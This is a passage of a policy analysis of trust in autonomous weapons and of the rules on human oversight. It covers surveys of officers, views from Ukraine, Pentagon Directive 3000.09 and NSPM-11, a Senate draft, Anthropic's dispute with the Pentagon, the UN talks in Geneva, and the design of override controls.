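The American sample was small. According to Modern War Institute's *Trust but Verify*, nearly 100 officers gave usable answers, and they do not represent the Army or Navy as a whole. That article treats the survey as evidence about machines on the battlefield, while the 2026 paper applies it to strategic decisions. The battlefield interpretation seems to fit better because the officers read about forces adopting a new technology in a war.

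In November 2023 Lushenko put similar questions to nearly 500 students training to become officers. They trusted the technology more than the serving officers did and would accept lower accuracy, especially if it contributed a lot to the mission. Both groups were rating imaginary machines, so the students' greater trust isn't evidence that they judged the technology better.

### When support exceeds trust

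People sometimes support the use of a technology they do not trust. To test for this, Kreps, George and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring the artificial intelligence “Trust paradox”*, surveyed 1,008 American adults about AI in five areas, including armed drones. Support exceeded trust most clearly for police surveillance, so the study is weaker evidence that this happens with weapons.

Lushenko (2023), in *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies...*, argued that officers may support such technologies without trusting them. The evidence came from a survey of war college officers. One group read about a military AI technology in general terms. The other four read about AI that made either battlefield or strategic decisions, under either human or machine oversight. All the officers rated their trust in the technology and their support for it.

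The results support a narrower claim. For strategic decisions under machine oversight, trust and support were both lower than in the general group, by 18.8% and 18.3%. They diverged mainly for battlefield decisions under machine oversight, where support was about 6.5% higher than in the general group and significantly higher than trust. This exception is important because, of the four cases, it is the closest to an autonomous weapon. But the officers were again a convenience sample, and Lushenko divided them among five groups, so each figure may be based on few people.

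A gap between averages also does not prove that officers support weapons they distrust. If average support were 3.4 out of 5 and average trust 3.1, support would exceed trust even though the typical officer mildly trusted the weapon. A better test would count the officers who gave a high score for support and a low one for trust.

Officers who did answer this way would not necessarily be contradicting themselves, because they could doubt that a weapon will work as expected and still support it if the alternatives are worse. Given the figures CSIS gathered in Ukraine, a commander could reasonably choose drones that navigate autonomously over hand-steered ones while still expecting about one in four of the autonomous drones to fail. Kreps and colleagues found similar reasoning among the public, including a belief that the benefits outweigh the risks and a hope that later versions will be more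 trustworthy.

Some of the reasons are worse. Kreps and colleagues also found a fear of missing out, and Lushenko found that officers tended to trust AI more if they thought other countries' adoption of it forced the United States to follow. A rival's purchase of a weapon may be a reason to want one, but it isn't evidence that the weapon works.

Low trust also does not guarantee careful supervision. The students in Skitka's study doubted their aid but still followed most of its wrong prompts. An army therefore cannot rely on officers to catch a weapon's errors just because they distrust it.

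### Controllers who preferred a pilot overhead

*Trust, Confidence, and the Future of Warfare* (Macdonald and Schneider, 2018) describes a gap that can run the other way. Macdonald and Schneider asked about 450 American controllers and observers, who direct air strikes from the ground, whether they preferred crewed aircraft or drones. They define confidence as the belief that a drone can complete the mission, and trust as the willingness to use it. Their "confidence" is therefore close to what Lushenko's 2023 article calls "trust", and their "trust" is closer to Lushenko's "support", so a reader who compares the headlines without the definitions could easily get the results backwards.

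The controllers generally preferred crewed aircraft, particularly when troops were under fire. They wanted "pilots with skin in the game", according to a passage quoted in War on the Rocks. The drones in the survey were remotely piloted, not autonomous. Their pilots could refuse or stop an attack, which is as much human control as most critics of autonomous weapons ask for. That was not enough to win the controllers' trust, because they also cared whether the pilot shared their danger.

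Jon Askonas and Colby Howard replied in War on the Rocks that limited experience with drones might have skewed these views. On average, only 20% of the strikes the controllers had directed involved drones. *Why Drones Are Still the Future of War* (2018), from the Center for a New American Security, likewise predicted that troops would learn to trust drones.

Macdonald and Schneider tested whether experience with drones affected controllers' preference for them. Controllers who had worked with drones more than average liked them slightly more, but if experience had no effect, a difference that large would still appear by chance about 31% of the time. The preference for drones doubled among controllers who had more contact with drone pilots, and chance alone would produce that result about 11% of the time. Neither result is strong enough to settle the argument. The sample also grew through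 personal contacts, so it may have included groups of friends with similar opinions. The answers date from 2014 and early 2015.

People with less experience sometimes trust AI more, as the student officers did compared with the war college officers. In Horowitz and Kahn's experiment, people who knew a little about AI changed their answers on its advice most often. A survey of people who have never used an autonomous weapon may therefore overstate or understate how much they would trust it after using it.

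### Opinions from Ukraine and behaviour under fire

The most useful opinions would come from soldiers who fight alongside these drones. Jungherr and colleagues did not include Ukraine, and no published survey appears to have asked Ukrainian soldiers whether they trust autonomous weapons. Ukraine's army could ask them through the official app it already uses for surveys. Shevko reports in *Ukrainian service members want changes to basic training program* that more than 36,000 service members used it to answer questions about basic training in late 2025.

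The only evidence so far comes from interviews. One person who had spoken with several branches of the Ukrainian military told GZERO Media that all of them said "we don't trust technology yet" and wanted humans in the loop. According to the BBC's *The new AI arms race changing the war in Ukraine*, Ukrainian developers are also cautious about defence systems that rely entirely on AI. These second-hand reports cannot show how common the view is among ordinary soldiers.

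The GZERO interviewee added that ethical questions were not Ukraine's first priority. If that is right, these soldiers want human control for a different reason from people who think machines should never decide who lives or dies. The soldiers might give up the human check if the software improved, but the moral objection would remain however accurate the weapons became. If a survey's only question is whether a human should stay in control, both groups would appear to agree.

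Even a large survey of combat troops would record what they expect to do, which may differ from what they do under fire. A drone operator may sincerely promise to check every target, then face ten targets with only a few seconds for each. An army could measure the difference by asking operators before a deployment how they would use the weapon, then comparing each operator's answers with logs of what that person approved, questioned and stopped.

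## Policy documents: what must be shown before such a weapon is used

Policy documents set out what an army must show before it uses an autonomous weapon. They are good evidence of what a government has promised and where it has left itself discretion, but they cannot show whether officials and crews keep those promises. The main American rules are public, but even officials sometimes describe them incorrectly.

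### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The Pentagon issued Directive 3000.09 in November 2012. Its stated aim, as quoted by the Federation of American Scientists, was to "minimize the probability and consequences of failures" that could lead to unintended engagements. A 2023 revision lengthened the directive from 15 pages to 24. According to Breaking Defense, the revision added ethical principles, a flowchart and a working group, but no major new limits. Michael Horowitz, the Pentagon official who presented it, told reporters that it was "not a major policy change" and that the directive did not prohibit any particular weapon. Human Rights Watch also found no radical change and called the revision an inadequate response to the risks.

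The best-known requirement is that designers let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The U.S. Department of Defense does not define "appropriate". Just Security reports that in 2016 American diplomats told the United Nations the vagueness was deliberate, because the right level depends on the weapon and its surroundings. This is reasonable because a gun that shoots down missiles at sea needs less human judgment per shot than a drone that hunts vehicles near a village. But without a definition, it is very hard to prove that any weapon fails the requirement.

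The testing rules are more specific, and they are sensible safeguards against brittleness. A weapon has to work "in realistic operational environments against adaptive adversaries", so a classifier tested only on pictures from its own training range would not qualify. Before the weapon is fielded, someone must also be monitoring for changes in the surroundings, the input data or the way troops use it that could make it fail. Engineers must retest the software after changing it, and show that they can reprogram it quickly if it goes wrong.

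The directive sets no numerical threshold for reliability, however. Testers must establish reliability to "a sufficient standard", in keeping with the harm that an unintended engagement could do, and a senior official oversees the setting of minimum thresholds. Showing that a weapon meets a stricter limit on wrongful attacks takes more trials without such an attack, so the threshold largely determines how much testing the weapon needs.

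The duty to stop or ask an operator when an attack exceeds the intended time or area works only if the weapon can detect its own error. If a drone has labelled a tractor as a launcher with high confidence, nothing would prompt it to stop or ask.

Operators must also get clear feedback on the state of the system, and know which actions are theirs and which are automatic. Following each rule might have prevented one of the accidents described earlier. In Iraq in 2003, the Patriot's tactical director apparently did not realise that a launcher made ready would fire by itself. The sailors on the Gettysburg did not know that their IFF was failing, even though the Pentagon had reissued the directive almost two years earlier.

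### No rule that a person approves each attack

In June 2026 a defence official told the Washington news site NOTUS that, under the directive, a human operator "has always been in the loop" when troops use autonomous capabilities (*The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*). The text of the directive does not support this, because its conditions for developing and fielding autonomous weapons would serve little purpose if a person had to approve every attack.

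The official may have meant that a person always decides to launch the weapon, or may have been describing current practice. Just Security takes the directive to mean that the American military does not currently authorise any offensive fully autonomous weapon, and says there are no known reports that it has used one, but adds that the Pentagon has never said so directly. If a person does approve every offensive attack today, no general rule in the directive requires it, and the Pentagon could change the practice without rewriting the directive.

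The directive also does not cover systems that are not weapons, such as Maven and other decision-support software. Yet the school strike in Minab shows that an error in target data can be as deadly as an error in a weapon.

### Senior review and its exemptions

Three senior officials must normally approve an autonomous weapon twice, before formal development and again before fielding. The undersecretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part both times, joined by the undersecretary for research the first time and the undersecretary for acquisition the second. In the first review, they mostly examine designs and plans. Before fielding, they must verify results, including realistic tests, a legal review, and a demonstration that the controls and training let people exercise judgement.

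Four groups of weapons skip this review, though ordinary testing and purchasing rules still apply to them:

- semi-autonomous weapons
- supervised autonomous weapons that defend bases, or vehicles and ships with people on board, against sudden or massed attacks by attacking objects and not people
- supervised autonomous weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels on operations, again by attacking objects
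- autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-physical force, such as jamming, against objects

The exemption for defending crews follows the argument from speed, which is strongest for missiles at sea. That exemption also appears to cover the kind of automatic air defence that has repeatedly fired on friendly forces. The exemption for uncrewed vessels is harder to justify, because it lets their defences skip the same review that a warship's can skip. If a missile hits an empty drone boat, the navy loses a boat but no crew, so the boat's defences should need much stronger evidence before firing than a warship's do.

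Because semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from senior review, their definition matters a great deal. A swarm that hunts the scattered tanks of a formation an operator selected earlier needs two senior reviews if the hunt counts as choosing new targets, but none if the swarm counts as semi-autonomous.

An approved weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures differ "substantially" from those that the officials reviewed. It is unclear whether retraining a classifier on last week's pictures would count as a substantial difference. An army that updates its models every few days could not have three busy Pentagon officials review each version, but any version may contain new errors. In practice, retesting would be the safeguard for most updates, and its quality would depend on the engineers and how much time they had.

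The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. The waiver does not cover the testing requirements, which are in a separate section. Outsiders cannot tell how often the Pentagon has used the waiver, or whether the reviewers have ever rejected a weapon. In DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy*, Brandi Vincent describes the department as "largely unforthcoming" about how it applies the directive.

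### The order to rewrite the directive

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, which gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive and required it to review the new version every year.

The memorandum tells the armed forces and intelligence agencies to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" and to adopt the newest commercial models without delay, but it also requires their AI to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. It defines reliability as performing without failure "under given conditions", and robustness as keeping up performance in varied circumstances, even "outside intended operating conditions". The landmine detector that did best in Italy and then missed most of the mines in the United States was reliable in this sense but not robust. If a new directive required evidence of such robustness,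 many weapons could not meet the requirement.

Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat and Marine veteran, objected to the haste in a letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth. Gallego (2026) warned that an update that weakened safeguards or reviews could lead to attacks on American troops, allies and local civilians. He also warned that an enemy might trick a hastily fielded weapon into killing people in a country that hosts American forces, to get its government to close the bases. Testers would have to look for this tactic separately, because most countermeasures are meant to make a weapon miss rather than hit the wrong people.

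Gallego sent Hegseth a letter with six questions and asked for answers by 26 June. One question was whether the Pentagon's autonomous warfare group had any staff dedicated to preventing civilian harm. About a week after sending the letter, Gallego told NOTUS he had not received a reply. Horowitz, who has since left the Pentagon, was less worried and trusted the military to want reliable weapons. Gallego wrote the letter before there was any new text, so he was warning about what haste might do, not criticizing actual changes.

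The Pentagon does not appear to have published a revised directive by early December, three months after the deadline, so the 2023 text is the latest public version. Nobody outside the government can say whether the revision will be looser or stricter. The White House also ordered a classified annex on sensitive matters, so some of the new rules may stay secret.

Other plans have moved faster. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reported that the Pentagon wants a new drone warfare headquarters to start operating by 1 October 2027. According to the memo, the defense secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary" if Congress does not pass the necessary legislation.

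Safeguards could also weaken without any change to the directive, which relies on the Pentagon's independent testing office to set standards for realistic tests and judge whether the weapons the office oversees have met them. The Pentagon's latest budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026).

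### What the Senate committee proposed

The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the annual defence bill on 10 June, five days after the president's order. The draft would write the directive's review process into law, so the Pentagon could no longer drop it on its own. The committee still supported autonomous weapons and urged the department to "maximize uses" of the technology.

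The draft keeps the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" but lists requirements for satisfying it. Operators must receive adequate monitoring data and be able to supervise the weapon, intervene or end its attack, and take manual control through a fail-safe. The weapon must also record the data and logic behind its choice of targets. Read literally, these requirements go well beyond the directive, which allows autonomous weapons that nobody supervises. A drone with no radio, like the later V2U, could not satisfy them. It is less clear how strictly the Pentagon would have to read them once jamming had cut a drone's link.

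The committee also wants a central record of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. This record would include near misses, which the public accident record mostly lacks, but calculating an error rate would also require a count of uneventful uses. A separate provision would forbid using AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon.

The bill had not reached the Senate floor by mid-June, and the Arms Control Association still described the provisions as a committee draft in its July/August issue. The provisions would bind the Pentagon only after both chambers passed them and the president signed them.

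### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Companies can also set conditions. Anthropic, the maker of Claude, refused to let the Pentagon use its models for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote on 26 February 2026 that frontier AI systems were "simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons" (Amodei, 2026, *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*).

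That claim is narrower than many arguments against such weapons because it covers only frontier systems, the most capable general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots. It does not cover a Phalanx gun or the small detectors that drones carry. Amodei also did not oppose autonomous weapons in principle, and wrote that they "may prove critical for our national defense". Anthropic had offered to help the Pentagon make the models more reliable, but the Pentagon had not accepted.

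A frontier model is too large to run on a small drone's computer, so it is more likely to be used in command software that plans an operation and assigns targets to many simpler weapons. Scale AI calls something close to this "agentic warfare", and Just Security points out that its place in the Pentagon's categories is unclear. The dispute may therefore matter most for this kind of software, which the current directive describes less well than other systems.

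The statement gives no test results. Anthropic's judgement is more credible because the company knows its models' failures better than most outsiders and was risking a valuable customer. But the company also benefits from a reputation for caution, and the models have changed since February. The claim is expert testimony, and a realistic test of a particular model in a particular weapon would be better evidence.

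Amodei said the Pentagon would sign contracts only with AI companies that accepted "any lawful use" of their models. It threatened to remove Anthropic from its systems, to label the company a "supply chain risk", and to invoke the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government direct private industry. Amodei called the last two threats contradictory, because the label implied that Anthropic was a danger, while invoking the Act implied that Claude was essential.

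The Pentagon makes a serious argument that elected governments, not companies, should decide how a country fights, and that a supplier that can withdraw a tool in wartime is a military weakness. Amodei accepted that military decisions belong to the department. The defence official who spoke to NOTUS in June placed responsibility for any AI tool with the operator and the chain of command, "not within the software itself". That settles who is responsible, but it does not make the software more reliable. Requiring its use to be "lawful" does not make it more reliable either, because no law sets how many mistakes a weapon may make.

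After Anthropic refused, the Pentagon took what the Arms Control Association calls "unprecedented coercive actions" against it in February and March. Meanwhile, American forces were reportedly using Claude in the war with Iran, which began two days after the statement. In June the president made the Pentagon's position general policy. Under NSPM-11, companies must not be able to disable or restrict an AI system that troops depend on, and agencies must, as far as the law permits, end contracts with suppliers that repeatedly violate the policy. Agencies can grant exceptions for up to a year. The order does not name Anthropic, but a supplier that insisted on the same restrictions could now lose other government work.

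### Geneva: agreement to keep drafting

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 member states. Just before their meeting in November 2026, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed that formal negotiations begin. Around 100 countries, the UN secretary-general, the Pope and the Red Cross wanted legally binding rules soon, according to Geo News' *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026). The United States, Russia and Israel were opposed.

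The talks ended after four in the morning on 21 November. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that states agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028. They left open whether it would be binding. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a "significant achievement" but conceded that the glass might be half empty. Campaigners saw the result as two more years of delay. A diplomat from a country that wanted new laws told reporters that it was "disappointing but could have been much worse" (The News International, *'Killer robots'*, 2026).

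Because the convention works by consensus, any one member can block a text, even if a large majority wants binding rules. Supporters could write a treaty outside the convention, as governments did with the 1997 ban on anti-personnel mines. But the United States, Russia and Israel never joined that ban, and they would probably stay out of a new treaty too. It might still put pressure on them, but would not bind them.

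A binding text would also have to settle the questions the American directive leaves open. A rule that specified what information and how much time an operator must have would be harder to negotiate and harder to evade than one that required only "human control".

### Matching controls to failures

Neither the directive nor the Senate draft prescribes a specific override design. Designers and commanders can choose among several controls, each of which stops only some failures.

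| Control | What it can stop | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Abort link | An attack on a wrong target that somebody notices | The enemy jams the link, nobody can see the target, or there is too little time |
| Limits on area and time | Attacks far from the intended place, or long after the situation has changed | The wrong target is inside the limits |
| Limits on target type | Attacks on kinds of object that nobody meant to attack | The classifier gives the object a permitted label |
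| Default to no attack | Attacks on weak evidence or without contact | The classifier is confident and wrong, or the threat was real |
| Staged fielding | A flaw in every copy of the weapon | The early stages did not include the conditions that cause the failure |

An abort link stops a wrongful attack only if the operator notices the mistake and the abort order arrives in time. Suppose an operator notices half of the wrong targets, the order gets through 80% of the time, and it arrives early enough in 90% of those cases. The link then prevents 36% of the wrongful attacks. A better radio could raise that to 45% at most, so in this example an army would gain more by helping operators notice mistakes.

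A weapon's default behaviour matters most when its link to the operator fails. If the enemy jams that link, a drone that attacks unless ordered to stop will still attack, but one that needs continuous permission will not. Requiring continuous permission suits a drone searching farmland better than a ship's last defence against missiles, but armies that face heavy jamming will resist this requirement even for search drones.

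Limits on area and time reduce the number of chances to make a mistake. Suppose a classifier mistakes 1% of civilian vehicles for rocket launchers, and its errors are independent. A drone that passes ten civilian vehicles has about a 10% chance of misidentifying at least one. If it passes 200, the chance is 87%. To bring that back to 10% without shrinking the search area, engineers would have to make the error rate 20 times lower. A commander can get the same benefit by choosing a smaller search area, provided the launcher is inside it.

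A limit on target type is weak if it depends on the same classifier that may be wrong. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado was under such a limit, but the computer had labelled the aircraft as a permitted target. Requiring separate evidence would be safer. For example, a drone hunting air defence radars could be allowed to attack only if a second sensor picked up radar signals from the object its camera had identified. An enemy could still fool the drone with a decoy transmitter, but the drone would not attack a passing tractor that its camera had mistaken for a radar.

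Staged fielding could begin with software that only records what it would have attacked, while people choose the real targets. This produces many trials at no risk to bystanders, but someone has to check the recorded choices independently, since the people may also be wrong. Later, an army could install each new version on a few weapons first. In the earlier example, a flaw shared by 50 drones led to 50 wrongful attacks in a quarter of an hour, but there would have been five if only five drones had the new version. An early stage without accidents does not prove that the weapon is safe, because an enemy might save its best trick until every drone has the update.

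These controls work better together if they do not depend on the same sensor, map or radio. None of them corrects a mistaken belief about a place. If a commander thinks a school is a barracks, a weapon can hit it with the right label and within the set time and area.

### Humans as handlers

Some errors are foreseeable only to a person who knows the weapon well. Wood therefore proposes that soldiers treat opaque AI systems somewhat as military dog handlers treat their dogs. A handler cannot explain how a dog thinks, but has trained with the dog long enough to sense when it may misbehave, and decides when to let it off the leash. In Wood's view, trust in an opaque weapon should rest on similar familiarity rather than on a full technical explanation.

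Handlers would join while engineers were still training the software. They would learn what data it was trained on and what mistakes it made, and they would try to trick or break it. In the field, they would have to refuse an order to use the weapon where they judged the danger to civilians too great. Afterwards, they would help investigate failures and have a say in retraining. Because they would know the system and decide when to release it, Wood holds them responsible for what it does.

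The proposal fits one of the clearest lessons of the Patriot accidents, that crews need to know what testers know about a weapon's errors. A handler who had watched the classifier confuse tractors with launchers would hesitate to release the weapon at harvest time. The proposal also has some experimental support, since Skitka's students followed fewer wrong prompts after a lesson about that kind of error.

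Wood calls the proposal a sketch and lists several ways machines differ from dogs. A flaw can spread through a network to many weapons at once. Dogs make mistakes out of fear or frenzy, while software fails because of bad data, programming errors or enemy interference, so handlers would have to learn different warning signs. Handlers might also grow too attached to their machines. Wood cites a bomb disposal soldier who ran 164 feet under machine-gun fire to recover a robot. One remedy would be to let handlers train with a program that engineers load into a replaceable machine before each mission, so they would keep their partner if the machine were lost.

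Other difficulties may be more serious. A dog changes little from one day to the next, but a software update can change a classifier overnight, and the handler's instincts would then be about the old version. A handler also learns by watching the dog, whereas a drone without a radio sends nothing back. One person may have to release dozens of drones at a time. Research on complacency also gives reason to doubt gut feelings about a machine that has worked well for months, since even experts stop checking it.

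The proposal is also weak on responsibility. It is fair to blame handlers who knew of a danger and released the weapon anyway. But if an army gave handlers a week with the software and no real power to refuse, the title would only make them easier to blame, as in Elish's moral crumple zone. The proposal is worth trying with small numbers of weapons that change slowly, and an experiment could test whether handlers predict the software's failures better than ordinary operators do.

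### Whether oversight rules make bad weapons acceptable

All these rules assume that human oversight does some good. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), by Ben Green of the University of Michigan, challenged that assumption. Green examined 41 policies on overseeing government algorithms, such as those that help decide who stays in jail before trial. He argued that people are mostly unable to do what these policies require of them, and that the policies then cause harm of their own because they make faulty algorithms look acceptable and let the officials and companies behind them shift the blame to the person overseeing the algorithm.

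Green's argument also applies to weapons, though Green was not writing about them. An official who assures the public that a human is always in the loop makes an autonomous weapon sound safer, even though the directive does not require this and the human may have only seconds to act. The experiments on automation bias also support Green's doubts about what people can do.

One reply is that oversight sometimes works. The child-welfare screeners relied less on their risk tool when its score was wrong, and NORAD's officers caught every false alarm. Both groups had other information and enough time to use it. On this view, the problem is that the rules require a person but not those conditions, and they should require both.

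Another reply is that oversight rules are not the reason armies buy these weapons. Russia removed the modem from the V2U without waiting for anyone's reassurance. A government that abolished its oversight rule might still keep the weapon, but without a human veto over it. This argument is persuasive for a country at war, but less so where a legislature must approve the money and promises of human control help win its votes.

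Green proposes that an agency justify using an algorithm at all and show evidence that its planned form of oversight works. He thinks the public or its representatives should then review that case before the agency goes ahead, and he does not want the algorithm left in charge without people. The Pentagon's directive satisfies part of this proposal on paper, because officials must verify before a weapon is fielded that its controls and training have been shown to allow human judgement. The directive has no equivalent of the public review, and exempt weapons do not need the senior review either.

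Secrecy is an obstacle, since an enemy could exploit a published list of a classifier's weaknesses. But the Pentagon could give Congress the full test results and publish a few figures that reveal little about them, such as the share of planted false targets that operators rejected in exercises. If that share were low, the human check would be a poor reason to approve the weapon.
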